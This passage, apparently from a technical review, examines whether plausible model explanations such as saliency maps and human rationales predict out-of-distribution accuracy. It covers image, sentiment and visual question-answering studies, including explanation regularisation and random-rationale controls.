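The researchers then scored 195 existing classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in which they had planted no cue. Some accurate models had low alignment, and some inaccurate ones had high alignment. ResNeSt-269e, a large convolutional network, had an accuracy of 85%, and its top pixel was inside the marked box in 45% of photographs. A small version of MobileNetV3, another convolutional network, had an accuracy of 63%, and its top pixel was inside the box in 78% of photographs. Choosing between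 these two by alignment would select the model that is 22 percentage points less accurate.

Region overlap and the pointing game ranked the 195 models similarly (Spearman correlation 0.90). The choice of attribution technique affected the ranking more. With plain gradients, transformers scored lower than convolutional networks, partly because the transformers' heat maps were blocky. Bang and colleagues warn against comparing the two kinds of model directly.

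They also tested whether alignment on ImageNet predicted performance on CIFAR-100, a set of small images with different labels. They kept each network's internal features, trained a new final classifier on one example per class, and measured its accuracy. Alignment did not predict this accuracy. The result is only indirect evidence about distribution shift, because the networks had to learn new categories instead of recognising the old ones in a new setting. Bang and colleagues add that good alignment may be unnecessary for CIFAR-100, where most images contain a single object.

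### A user study that found no improvement

Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, again used human judges, but added a control group. They recruited 43 people with some machine learning experience and excluded one who had misunderstood the instructions. The participants compared two networks meant to detect buses and trains. One was trained on correct labels. The other was trained on a set in which every positive example was a car, van or truck, so it learned to detect those vehicles instead.

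All participants first studied 32 example images with both networks' answers and confidence levels. They answered three questions about which network to deploy and twelve about which network was more likely to be right on a particular image. One group saw no explanations. The others saw saliency maps, which are heat maps of the attributions, either with only the examples or with both the examples and the questions. Two kinds of map came from standard techniques, SmoothGrad and GradCAM.

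The third kind was a synthetic "oracle", which the researchers drew by rule to reveal the answer. If a network detected a bus or train, its map highlighted a vehicle, or an arbitrary rectangle if the image contained none. If it detected nothing, its map highlighted some other object. When the two networks agreed, the more confident one had the brighter map.

| Explanation | Shown with examples only | Shown with examples and questions |
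|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 48.9% |
| GradCAM | 68.6% | 66.7% |
| Oracle | 72.2% | 75.6% |

No difference from the control group was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The closest to significance was a harmful one, the fall to 48.9% with SmoothGrad (p = 0.010, against a threshold of 0.0083).

Each group had only about six people and about 90 answers, so an improvement had to be roughly 16 points to count as significant. The 12-point gain with SmoothGrad in the examples-only group could therefore be real, and the study is weak evidence that SmoothGrad and GradCAM don't help. The oracle result is more informative, because participants who had worked out how to read the oracle maps could have answered all twelve image questions correctly, and the study was large enough to detect an improvement of that size. People evidently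 did not learn to read the maps from 32 examples.

The participants' descriptions suggest what went wrong. Five of the 12 people with oracle maps noticed that one network mistook cars for buses or trains, compared with one of the six without explanations and three of the 24 with ordinary maps. The oracle maps helped some people understand the flaw, but those people didn't use that understanding well enough to make clearly better choices. People who had maps during the questions tended to interpret each map separately. Those who had seen maps only with the examples more often took the sensible approach of looking for a similar example and checking which network had been right.

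### Why the results differ

The studies asked different questions of different judges:

| Study | How the models differed | Test data | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues, human experiment | Researchers removed irrelevant words from one training set | OOD websites | 100 crowd workers per condition | 89% chose correctly in the best condition |
| Jia and colleagues | Stage of training | ID | Automatic score plus accuracy | Gain of less than one point |
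| Bang and colleagues, digits and smiles | Researchers planted a cue in one training set | Cue removed | Automatic score | Correct choice in both pairs |
| Im and colleagues | Researchers gave one model wrong labels | Same image source | About six people per condition | No significant improvement |

The clearest successes came when the flaw was large and visible in the highlighted words or regions. It is easy to see that "Posting" is irrelevant to religion, or that a coloured square is not part of a digit. The flaw in the study by Im and colleagues was harder to see in a heat map. The map may highlight the car both for a network that mistakes cars for buses and for a good network that correctly answers that there is no bus, so the networks' answers reveal the mistake more directly than the maps do.

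People also started with different information in the two studies. In the newsgroup experiment, the available accuracy figures favoured the wrong classifier, so explanations could help a lot. In the bus and train study, people had 32 labelled examples of the same kind as the questions, which were a good guide on their own. Im and colleagues did not test a distribution shift, which they list among the situations that still need study, so their result doesn't contradict the newsgroup experiment. It does show that people can fail to benefit from an explanation even when it contains the answer.

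An automatic score avoids such misreadings and can cover thousands of images, but it applies one fixed rationale. For example, a person who saw the heat maps of the network that looked at noses might have accepted the nose as reasonable evidence of a smile, or at least as better evidence than hair.

In the experiments where explanations identified the better model under a shift, the researchers had created the flaw themselves, so it remains unclear how well explanations expose a spurious feature that nobody suspects. They had also made the difference between the models large, at 12 points on the religion websites, 26 on the smiles and 52 on the digits. A developer choosing between random seeds usually has neither advantage. None of these studies ranked a pool of ordinary models with similar ID accuracy by the plausibility of their explanations and compared that ranking with the models' accuracy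 on the same task in a new setting.

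## Whether plausibility predicts out-of-distribution accuracy

Two other studies did make that comparison, and neither found that plausibility helped identify the models that would be most accurate on new data. Ferreira and colleagues tested sentiment classifiers, many of which differed only in their random seed. *VISFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) tested models that answer questions about images. The sentiment study used small groups and reported its results as scatter plots, so it doesn't rule out a weak relationship. *VISFIS* measured the correlations and also tested alternatives to plausibility that don't depend on an attribution technique.

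### Sentiment classifiers trained with 15 seeds

Ferreira and colleagues built every classifier from BigBird-RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer that can process long texts. They fine-tuned it on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, using 6,920 for training and 872 for validation.

The researchers trained 15 baseline classifiers on the labels alone. They trained another 90 on human rationales as well, using explanation regularisation (ER), which adds a loss that penalises a classifier when its attributions disagree with the rationales. These 90 form six groups of 15, one for each combination of attribution technique (top-layer attention, rollout or input-times-gradient) and strictness in enforcing agreement (loose or strict). The researchers had already used validation losses to decide when to stop each run, so they only had to choose between finished runs.

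The OOD data were 399 full-length film reviews from the Movies collection, and 5,000 reviews each from IMDB, Yelp and Amazon's film and television section. These differ from SST-2 in length, and the Yelp reviews also differ in subject because they are about businesses.

The baseline classifiers' F1 scores had a standard deviation of 0.6 points on the validation sentences, 1.0 on Yelp and 1.6 on IMDB. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the best of 15 runs will on average score about 1.7 standard deviations above a run picked at random. A developer who could identify the best run for each dataset would therefore have gained about 1.7 points on Yelp and 2.8 on IMDB.

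The researchers looked for such a signal by plotting each classifier's OOD F1 against each candidate signal. They tried validation F1 and several measures of plausibility on the validation sentences. They measured plausibility by AUC with attributions from top-layer attention, rollout and DecompX, and also by average precision and recall at $k$ with DecompX. They report no clear correlation with OOD F1 for any signal on any dataset.

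They then measured plausibility on the OOD data itself, using Movies, which comes with human rationales, and the 50 Yelp reviews they had annotated. If plausibility had failed only because a model's explanations change between SST-2 and the new reviews, a correlation should have appeared here, but again they found none. A developer could hardly use this measure anyway. Annotators mark a rationale for a particular label, so anyone who has rationales for the new data also has labels and can measure accuracy directly.

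Validation F1 didn't rank the individual runs by OOD performance, but its group averages were more informative. The two groups with the lowest validation F1, at 90.8 and 90.6, also had the lowest F1 on all four OOD datasets. Every other group scored at least 92.9 on validation. A developer choosing by validation F1 would therefore have avoided the two worst training methods. Choosing by plausibility would have favored them, because those two groups, both trained under strict ER, had the most plausible explanations according to DecompX.

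### How much the sentiment result rules out

The plots come without correlation coefficients, and each group is small. With 15 runs, a correlation has to exceed about 0.51 to be significant at the 5% level, so a true correlation of 0.5 would go undetected about half the time. Such a correlation would still be useful, because choosing the run with the most plausible explanations from 15 baseline runs would gain about 0.9 points on Yelp and 1.4 on IMDB over a random choice.

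Plotting several groups together gives 60 or 105 points, enough to detect much weaker correlations if all the classifiers came from one population. But they come from different training methods, and mixing groups can create or hide a trend, as it did in Teney and colleagues' study of tissue images. One of the strict ER groups is also a filtered sample, because only about one in three of its runs trained successfully and the researchers ran more until they had 15 successful ones.

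The test on OOD plausibility is weaker than it looks because it relied on input-times-gradient, which was also less faithful than DecompX and ALTI in the researchers' own ablation tests. On the 50 Yelp reviews, the baseline classifiers' average AUC with input-times-gradient was 0.515, barely above chance, with a standard deviation between seeds of only 0.014. With so little separation between marked and unmarked words, and so little variation between candidates, the scores had little chance of ranking the candidates.

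Fifty reviews are also too few to measure F1 well. One review changes the score by about two points, which is more than the standard deviation of 1.6 between baseline seeds. The group trained under strict ER with input-times-gradient averaged 94.5 on the 50 reviews, against 93.7 for the baselines, but 89.0 on the larger Yelp sample, against 94.4. A developer who compared the two groups on the 50 reviews, all of them short, would have picked the strict ER group, even though it did worse on the larger sample.

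The study also covers only one task and one pretrained model. Ferreira and colleagues think other tasks are unlikely to give different results, because their questions concern ER in general. That is a guess, but sentiment is a fairly favourable case for plausibility, because a few words often provide much of the evidence and most words of praise in a film review are also praise elsewhere. If highlighting the right words were enough to predict accuracy on new data, the study's results should have shown it.

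A small result on hate speech points the other way. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* tests DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, on a different collection of social media posts from the one it was trained on. Compared with ordinary training, training partly on rationales raised plausibility by about 1.1% and OOD performance by 0.47%, but lowered ID accuracy by 0.8%. A different setting raised OOD performance by 1.32% and plausibility by 0.97%, but lowered ID accuracy by 3.64%. The larger OOD gain came with the slightly smaller gain in plausibility. Differences this small could also come from the random seed.

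### Testing for the right reasons without attributions

Ying and colleagues worked on visual question answering, in which a model gets an image and a question such as "What colour is the cube next to the sphere?" and chooses an answer from a fixed list. They trained one model, UpDn, from scratch and also used LXMERT, a larger pretrained transformer. An object detector first finds rectangular regions, or boxes, in the image and turns each into a vector, and both models take these vectors as input instead of pixels.

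The human rationales are importance scores for these boxes. In CLEVR-XAI, a dataset of computer-generated scenes, the scores come from exact outlines of the relevant objects. In VQA-HAT, they come from people who used a mouse to uncover parts of a blurred photograph. In GQA, another collection of photographs, they come from records of which objects each question refers to.

The researchers created the distribution shift by grouping questions by their first few words. For each group, they put 80% of the questions in one set and 20% in the other, choosing at random which set got the larger share. Question types that are common in training are therefore often rare in the OOD test. On CLEVR-XAI, ordinary UpDn models were 71.4% accurate on ID data and 36.8% accurate on OOD data. The OOD accuracy depends heavily on the random split. Three new splits gave 50.4%, 57.7% and 58.8%.

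Plausibility in this study is the Spearman correlation between the human scores and the model's attributions for the boxes. The researchers also used three "right for the right reason" metrics, for which they changed the image instead of using attributions. They blanked out a box by replacing its vector with a fixed one. Let $x^{e}$ be an image with only the human-marked boxes left, $x^{u}$ the same image with only the unmarked boxes left, and $\hat{y}(\cdot)$ the model's answer.

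**Sufficiency** is accuracy on the marked boxes alone, or the share of questions for which

$$\hat{y}(x^{e}) = y$$

where $y$ is the correct answer. In the cube question, the model sees the cube and the sphere and nothing else, and should still get the colour right.

**Invariance** is the share of cases in which adding unmarked boxes leaves the answer unchanged:

$$\hat{y}(x^{e}) = \hat{y}(x^{e \cup s})$$

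Here $s$ is a random selection of unmarked boxes, and the researchers draw three per image. Putting a cylinder back in the background shouldn't change the colour of the cube. A model can score well on invariance by giving the same wrong answer every time.

**Uncertainty** is the average probability that the model gives its own answer when it sees only unmarked boxes:

$$\max_{y'} f(x^{u})_{y'}$$

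where $f(x^u)_{y'}$ is the probability of answer $y'$. Lower is better. A model that is 90% sure of the cube's colour without seeing the cube must be using something else, perhaps the wording of the question.

These metrics don't depend on attributions showing what the model uses. If they had predicted OOD accuracy and plausibility hadn't, the obvious explanation would have been that the attributions were unfaithful.

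### Predicting the accuracy of 100 models

Most of the models in the comparison came from an experiment on training. The researchers added objectives that reward a model for each of the behaviours above, or for attributions that match the human scores. VisFIS, their final method, combines four such objectives. Some of the results for UpDn on CLEVR-XAI are:

| Added training objective | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Sufficiency | Invariance | Uncertainty (lower is better) | Plausibility |
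|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 36.8 | 48.8 | 77.9 | 55.2 | 28.8 |
| Same answer when unmarked boxes are added | 71.2 | 35.9 | 72.5 | 93.1 | 76.3 | 14.3 |
| Low confidence on unmarked boxes alone | 71.3 | 38.3 | 10.8 | 86.6 | 4.2 | 8.6 |
| Correct answer from random boxes | 71.7 | 39.1 | 73.6 | 92.6 | 60.9 | 17.3 |
| Correct answer from marked boxes | 71.9 | 40.9 | 76.9 | 90.8 | 81.4 | 16.3 |
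| Attributions that match human scores | 72.0 | 41.6 | 61.2 | 79.5 | 64.2 | 37.2 |
| VisFIS | 72.8 | 43.8 | 76.7 | 91.7 | 43.6 | 22.7 |

Training with human rationales, VisFIS raised out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy by 7.0 points over ordinary training and by 4.7 over the best method without rationales. With random rationales, its OOD accuracy fell to 33.3%, so the gain came from the human information.

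The scores may still not rank the trained models by OOD accuracy. The models with the best invariance had the lowest OOD accuracy in the table. Training for low confidence on unmarked boxes cut sufficiency from 48.8% to 10.8%, but OOD accuracy rose. VisFIS models had the highest OOD accuracy but less plausible explanations than ordinary models. The metrics are also easy to raise without human rationales. Training on random subsets of boxes raised sufficiency to 73.6%, almost as high as training on the marked boxes did, probably because the models became used to partly blank images.

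The researchers published averages for ten training objectives, including the seven above. Across those averages, OOD accuracy correlates more strongly with ID accuracy (0.94) than with plausibility (0.37), although the ID accuracies span only 1.7 points.

For the formal test, they used 100 UpDn models and predicted each model's OOD accuracy from a weighted combination of metrics measured on ID data. They fitted the weights on 90 models, predicted the other 10, and calculated the correlation between predicted and actual OOD accuracy. They repeated this 10,000 times with different splits and averaged the correlations. They also tested three other combinations of model type and dataset, with 45 models each, predicting five at a time.

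| Metrics used for prediction | UpDn, CLEVR-XAI (100 models) | UpDn, VQA-HAT (45) | UpDn, GQA (45) | LXMERT, CLEVR-XAI (45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency alone | 0.333 | 0.627 | 0.584 | 0.553 |
| ID accuracy alone | 0.863 | 0.850 | 0.859 | 0.898 |
| ID accuracy and explanation metrics | 0.861 | 0.847 | 0.873 | 0.883 |
| ID accuracy and right-reason metrics | 0.852 | 0.846 | 0.875 | 0.859 |
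| ID accuracy and average confidence | 0.907 | 0.866 | 0.876 | 0.858 |
| All metrics | 0.891 | 0.816 | 0.832 | 0.768 |

In the pool of 100, adding the "explanation metrics" (plausibility and two measures of faithfulness) to ID accuracy changed the correlation with OOD accuracy from 0.863 to 0.861. Adding the three right-reason metrics lowered it to 0.852. On their own, invariance and uncertainty had correlations of 0.157 and 0.021 with OOD accuracy.

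Extra metrics can make predictions worse because the fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the 90 models used for fitting. On those models, adding the explanation metrics raised the correlation from 0.870 to 0.875, but the improvement disappeared on the held-out models. The risk grows with more metrics and fewer models, which may be why using all the metrics did so badly for LXMERT.

The published margins of error are tiny, at ±0.0018 for ID accuracy, but they appear to reflect the 10,000 repetitions and not the number of models. For 100 independent models, a correlation of 0.863 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.80 to 0.91. The results are best read as showing no detectable benefit from plausibility or the right-reason metrics. The small declines don't show that they do harm, and the gains on GQA, of 0.014 and 0.016, are too small to be evidence that they help.

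Sufficiency correlated moderately with OOD accuracy in the three smaller pools. But sufficiency partly measures accuracy, which a developer already knows from validation. Adding the right-reason metrics to ID accuracy improved the prediction of OOD accuracy only on GQA.

Adding average confidence on ID data raised the correlation most in the main pool, from 0.863 to 0.907, and it needs no human annotation. More confident models were slightly more accurate on OOD data. However, adding confidence lowered the correlation for LXMERT from 0.898 to 0.858, so it isn't dependable either.

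ID accuracy predicted OOD accuracy much better here than among the sentiment classifiers, partly because the two pools contained different kinds of variation. Despite that difference, neither study gives much reason to choose models by plausibility, which didn't make up for ID accuracy's poor predictions among the sentiment classifiers and added almost nothing to ID accuracy here.

Ying and colleagues conclude that they cannot recommend right-reason metrics for measuring out-of-distribution generalisation, though they still consider the behaviours these metrics assess desirable. They note that their results may apply only to models that receive boxes instead of pixels, and that they tested only one kind of distribution shift.

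### Plausible answers and plausible models

Across the UpDn models on CLEVR-XAI, the correlation between average plausibility and test accuracy was only 0.14 (± 0.19). The relationship was much stronger for individual answers, but only when the explanation was faithful.

They measured the faithfulness of each explanation in two ways. Let $\tilde{e}$ be the boxes with the highest attributions, $x^{\tilde{e}}$ the image with only those boxes, and $x^{-\tilde{e}}$ the image without them. For the model's original answer $\hat{y}$,

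$$\text{Suff} = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x^{\tilde{e}})_{\hat{y}}, \qquad \text{Comp} = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x^{-\tilde{e}})_{\hat{y}}$$

Suff and Comp are short for explanation sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Unlike right-reason sufficiency, both use the boxes that the attribution technique picks out, regardless of which ones a person would mark. Suppose a model gives "red" a probability of 0.80. If the probability is still 0.79 with only the top boxes and falls to 0.30 without them, Suff is 0.01 and Comp is 0.50. Both values suggest a faithful explanation, because the top boxes are enough to support the answer and the model's answer depends on them.

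The researchers sorted about four million answers by how faithful their explanations were, then fitted curves relating plausibility to the chance of a correct answer. Among the most faithful explanations, the chance of a correct answer was about 90% at the highest plausibility and about 12.5% at the lowest. Among unfaithful ones, plausibility made almost no difference. The pattern held, sometimes more weakly, for in-distribution and out-of-distribution questions, for all three datasets and for LXMERT.

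This fits the premise that an attribution is useful only if it shows what the model uses. When a faithful explanation points to the wrong object, the model probably relied on that object, and its answer is usually wrong. The answer may well be right if the explanation is unfaithful, because the explanation then reveals little about what the model used.

A model with more plausible explanations does not necessarily have more correct answers. To find out why, the researchers divided the models into three groups by average plausibility. In the low-plausibility group, 51% of the least plausible explanations fell into the worst category for faithfulness and 22% into the best. The figures were 2% and 85% in the middle group, and 24% and 45% in the high group. Models with low average plausibility thus had many implausible explanations that were also unfaithful, so their answers were often correct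 anyway. In the other groups, an implausible explanation more often indicated a mistake, and these mistakes offset the gains from plausible, faithful explanations.

An invented example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose answers are correct 90% of the time when the explanation is faithful and plausible, 20% when it is faithful and implausible, and 60% when it is unfaithful. Out of 100 answers, model A has 30 with faithful, plausible explanations, 10 with faithful, implausible ones and 60 with unfaithful, implausible ones. It gets 27 + 2 + 36 = 65 right. Model B has 60 with faithful, plausible explanations and 40 with faithful, implausible ones. It gets 54 + 8 = 62 right, fewer than model A, even though it has twice as many plausible explanations.

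Differences between questions could also contribute. If a scene contains few objects, it may be easier for a model both to look at the right one and to answer correctly. That would link plausibility to correctness across the four million answers, but it wouldn't help rank the many models that gave them, since they all answered the same questions, easy and hard. The researchers say that the relationship isn't necessarily causal.

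It is hard to repair the score by counting only plausible explanations that are also faithful, because the two measures of faithfulness can rank models differently. For ordinary UpDn models, keeping only the top boxes (Suff) lowered the probability of the original answer by 35 points on average, and removing them (Comp) lowered it by 48. For models trained on random boxes, keeping only the top boxes raised the probability by 5 points, and removing them lowered it by 22. The models trained on random boxes therefore have more faithful explanations than the ordinary models by Suff, but less faithful ones by Comp.

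Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023), in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, object to averaging the two measures separately. They found that many answers with good Suff scores had poor Comp scores, which is what happens when a model ignores the image. Their alternative applies both conditions to every question and uses the human-marked objects directly. An answer counts as well grounded if

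$$\hat{a}_{\text{all}} = \hat{a}_{\text{rel}} \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{a}_{\text{all}} \neq \hat{a}_{\text{irrel}}$$

where the three answers come from showing the model all the objects, only the relevant ones, and only the irrelevant ones. The correct answer plays no part in the definition, so a model can look at the right object and still name the wrong colour.

### OOD questions that models can answer without the right evidence

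Plausibility's failure to predict OOD accuracy might also be due to flaws in the OOD tests. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) argue that a model should not be able to pass a proper test without using the relevant part of the image. On such a test, every correct answer would be well grounded, so accuracy could never exceed the share of well-grounded answers.

Existing tests are far from this ideal. On the OOD part of a large GQA split built in the VisFIS study, UpDn answered 44.6% of the questions correctly, but only 23.5% of its answers were well grounded. About two-thirds of its correct answers failed the grounding test, and the share was similar for LXMERT. If models can answer this many questions correctly without looking where a person would, their accuracy need not depend much on whether they look there.

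Good grounding still went with correct answers on single questions. On the same OOD data, UpDn was right on 64% of the questions where its answer was well grounded and 39% of the others. On ID data, the figures were 77% and 61%, so grounding made more difference under the shift. But the share of well-grounded answers did not identify the more accurate of the two models:

| OOD test | UpDn: well grounded | UpDn: accuracy | LXMERT: well grounded | LXMERT: accuracy |
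|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large GQA split | 23.5% | 44.6% | 23.7% | 53.5% |
| GQA-OOD | 26.8% | 43.7% | 25.1% | 47.1% |
| VQA-CPv2 | 23.5% | 41.5% | 17.4% | 42.2% |

LXMERT was more accurate on all three tests. On the large GQA split, the two models' grounding was almost equal despite a nine-point difference in accuracy. On the other two, choosing by grounding would have selected UpDn, the less accurate model. The results are averages over five seeds, but they compare only two kinds of model, and LXMERT had the advantage of pretraining.

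The grounding test probably overstates how often models use the wrong evidence. On a yes-or-no question such as "Is the cube red?", a model that relies on the cube may answer "no" both when the cube is present and when it is missing, and the test counts that answer as badly grounded. An image with most of its objects removed is also unlike anything in ordinary training, so a changed answer may be due to the unfamiliar input.

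Even so, Reich and Schultz can reasonably defend right-reason metrics, because these might predict accuracy better on data where the shortcuts fail. To rely on that, a developer would have to know that the shortcuts fail in the new setting. If they still work there, a model that uses them will be accurate, and rejecting it for poor grounding may mean deploying a worse one.

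## What happens when models are trained to be plausible

If relying on the words people mark makes a classifier more accurate on new data, then training it to rely on those words should raise its OOD accuracy. Researchers can test this with explanation regularisation (ER), which trains a classifier this way. They can raise plausibility and see what else changes, which tells them more about cause and effect than comparing finished models does.

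Several studies support the claim that training on human rationales can improve OOD accuracy. It is easy to confuse this with the claim that a model's plausibility score shows whether the training helped that particular model. A developer choosing a model needs the second claim to be true, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

### The training objective

Ordinary training minimises a classification loss, which is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. ER adds an explanation loss:

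$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to the explanation. In the sentiment experiments by Ferreira and colleagues, the explanation loss is the average absolute difference between the attribution and the human rationale. For attention and rollout, they first scale the rationale so that it sums to 1. In the invented review "a dull plot but superb acting", the marked words "superb" and "acting" each get a target of 0.5, and the other four words get 0. If the model's attention weights are 0.05, 0.35, 0.10, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.15, the differences add up to 1.10, so the loss is 1.10/6, or about 0.18.

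This is joint ER, the looser version. The researchers chose $\lambda$ and the other settings by classification loss, so the explanation loss came second whenever the two conflicted. Their stricter version, constrained ER, puts a ceiling on the explanation loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}(\theta) \le b$$

They trained some models on the explanation loss alone and set the ceiling $b$ close to the lowest loss those models reached.

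### A higher score without a change in reliance

The attribution technique inside the loss is the guided technique. If ER makes a classifier rely more on the marked words, other techniques should also show it. These are the average AUCs on the SST-2 validation sentences, where 0.5 is chance:

| Training | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Input-times-gradient | ALTI | DecompX | DecompX with classifier |
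|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.356 | 0.279 | 0.507 | 0.590 | 0.575 | 0.585 |
| Joint, guiding attention | 0.786 | 0.279 | 0.506 | 0.645 | 0.578 | 0.584 |
| Joint, guiding rollout | 0.370 | 0.287 | 0.508 | 0.602 | 0.574 | 0.586 |
| Joint, guiding input-times-gradient | 0.446 | 0.276 | 0.538 | 0.617 | 0.576 | 0.580 |
| Constrained, guiding attention | 0.876 | 0.282 | 0.515 | 0.683 | 0.568 | 0.576 |
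| Constrained, guiding rollout | 0.632 | 0.891 | 0.676 | 0.879 | 0.813 | 0.769 |
| Constrained, guiding input-times-gradient | 0.639 | 0.429 | 0.815 | 0.748 | 0.648 | 0.613 |

Joint guidance of top-layer attention raised the AUC for that technique from 0.356 to 0.786, so a developer who scored the models with it would see a large improvement. But the AUC for DecompX with the classifier, one of the most faithful techniques in the ablation tests, barely changed, going from 0.585 to 0.584.

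Two further checks support this finding. The researchers compared each technique's ranking of the words in guided and ordinary classifiers, using the differences between ordinary classifiers with different seeds as a baseline. Attention guidance had a clear effect only on the attention rankings. They also measured plausibility layer by layer and found that it had changed only in the top layer.

ALTI is a partial exception, since its score rose from 0.590 to 0.645 under joint attention guidance and to 0.683 under the constraint. DecompX's result deserves more weight because DecompX covers more of the model, but the ALTI result suggests that reliance may still have changed slightly.

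Joint guidance of the two global techniques had little effect even on the guided scores. Rollout's AUC, for example, rose only from 0.279 to 0.287. A global technique's scores changed much only under the constraint, and then the other techniques' scores changed too. Constrained rollout guidance raised the AUC for DecompX from 0.575 to 0.813.

### Why one layer is easy to satisfy

By the top layer, the vector at the position of "superb" may contain mostly information from "but" and "dull". If the summary token attends mostly to that position, "superb" gets the highest top-layer attention score, even though the answer may depend on the other two words. Training can therefore reduce the explanation loss by changing which positions the summary token attends to, without changing which words its information comes from.

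Rollout is harder to satisfy because it follows the information down to the input. Ferreira and colleagues show the difference with a gradient, which determines how training adjusts the parameters. Let $h^l$ be the vectors at layer $l$ and let $a_l$ be the rollout scores there, calculated by a function $\rho$ from the vectors and the scores one layer below. Then

$$\frac{\partial a_l}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial \rho}{\partial h^l}\frac{\partial h^l}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial \rho}{\partial h^{l-1}}\frac{\partial h^{l-1}}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial \rho}{\partial a_{l-1}}\frac{\partial a_{l-1}}{\partial \theta}$$

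The last term contains the same kind of gradient for the layer below, so the calculation repeats for each lower layer. Top-layer attention has no such term. Guiding that attention can still change the lower layers, because $h^{l-1}$ depends on their parameters, but the loss doesn't directly penalise how those layers mix words.

The loss values show how much harder the global task is to combine with classification. Models trained on the explanation loss alone reached 0.030 for attention and 0.032 for rollout. Joint ER reached 0.040 for attention but only 0.064 for rollout, twice the minimum. The researchers then tried values of $\lambda$ up to 100. When $\lambda$ was large enough, both explanation losses fell to their minimum, but the classification loss rose, more for rollout than for attention.

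### What happened to accuracy

These are the average F1 scores over 15 seeds, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Training | SST-2 test (ID) | Movies | Yelp | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.4 (0.5) | 91.0 (4.4) | 94.4 (1.0) | 91.2 (1.6) | 83.9 (0.9) |
| Joint, attention | 94.3 (0.7) | 93.1 (2.4) | 95.1 (0.4) | 91.9 (1.1) | 84.1 (0.6) |
| Joint, rollout | 94.1 (0.8) | 92.7 (2.7) | 94.8 (0.7) | 91.9 (1.0) | 84.2 (0.5) |
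| Joint, input-times-gradient | 94.1 (0.6) | 91.1 (3.4) | 94.7 (0.5) | 91.3 (1.4) | 84.3 (0.9) |
| Constrained, attention | 94.5 (0.5) | 90.6 (4.8) | 94.5 (1.3) | 90.7 (2.2) | 83.4 (1.1) |
| Constrained, rollout | 91.1 (0.8) | 89.6 (2.7) | 92.4 (0.8) | 89.2 (0.9) | 81.4 (0.8) |
| Constrained, input-times-gradient | 91.6 (1.5) | 75.8 (15.1) | 89.0 (6.2) | 83.4 (7.6) | 80.0 (2.6) |

Joint ER raised the average on every OOD dataset, whichever technique it guided, but the gains were small. With attention guidance, F1 on Movies rose from 91.0 to 93.1, only about 1.6 standard errors given the spread between seeds. The gain on Yelp was about 2.4 standard errors. Ferreira and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to fewer runs that do very badly on new data, and the smaller standard deviations are consistent with that.

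More plausible attributions probably did not cause the gains. Joint rollout guidance barely changed any technique's AUC, yet it gained almost as much as attention guidance on Movies and just as much on IMDB. Constrained attention guidance produced the highest attention AUC, but its average was lower than ordinary training's on three of the four OOD datasets.

The groups also differed in their training settings, because the researchers tuned each one separately. The attention group used a lower learning rate than the ordinary classifiers, and the rollout group trained for at most 15 passes through the data instead of 25. Some of the small gains could come from those differences.

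The two groups that clearly relied more on the marked words, those guided with constrained rollout and constrained input-times-gradient, had the lowest F1 on every OOD dataset. The guidance carried over at least partly to new reviews. On the 50 annotated Yelp reviews, constrained rollout guidance raised the rollout AUC from 0.371 to 0.694, but on the full Yelp sample it lowered F1 from 94.4 to 92.4.

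With constrained rollout guidance, the classifier lost 3.3 points on ID data but only 1.5 to 2.5 points on OOD data. A defender of ER could argue that the marked words may be relatively robust and that the classifier lost too much other information. The input-times-gradient result doesn't fit this explanation, because that classifier lost 2.8 points on ID data and 15.2 on Movies. In any case, a developer wants the model that will be most accurate after deployment, even if another model's accuracy would drop less from ID to OOD data.

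It is not surprising that a strict constraint lowers accuracy, since it discourages the classifier from using informative words, such as "dull" and "but" in "a dull plot but superb acting". In *From Attribution to Action*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved the general point that a model restricted to some of the relevant features can't achieve a lower average error on ID data than the best model that uses all of them. Its best achievable error is higher if the missing features add information.

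### Random rationales that work as well

A gain from ER might come from the information in the human rationales or just from the extra loss. Training on wrong rationales is one way to find out. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) did this in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* for HINT and SCR, two methods of training models that answer questions about images. Both use gradients to measure how sensitive an answer is to each image region, and penalise the model when these sensitivities disagree with the human rationale.

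The out-of-distribution test was VQA-CPv2, a dataset in which the common answers to each type of question differ between the training and test sets. If "tennis" is the usual answer to "What sport is this?" in training, a model can learn to answer "tennis" without using the image, and it will then do badly on the test set.

An ordinary UpDn model scored 40.1% on the test. With human rationales, HINT raised this to 48.2% and SCR to 49.1%. When the researchers inverted the importance scores, so that training rewarded attention to the regions people had considered unimportant, HINT reached 48.0% and SCR 49.2%. With random scores, HINT reached 48.1% and SCR 49.1%, and these results hardly changed when the researchers drew new random scores on every pass through the data. The differences between versions of the same method were not statistically significant, and any two versions were both right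 or both wrong on about 90% or more of the questions.

Shrestha and colleagues think both methods work by making the model forget which answers were common in training. Accuracy on the training set fell from 84.0% to between 70% and 76%. To test the idea, they replaced the explanation loss with a term that pushes the score of every answer towards zero, including the correct one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{BCE}(P, y) + \lambda\,\text{BCE}(P, 0)$$

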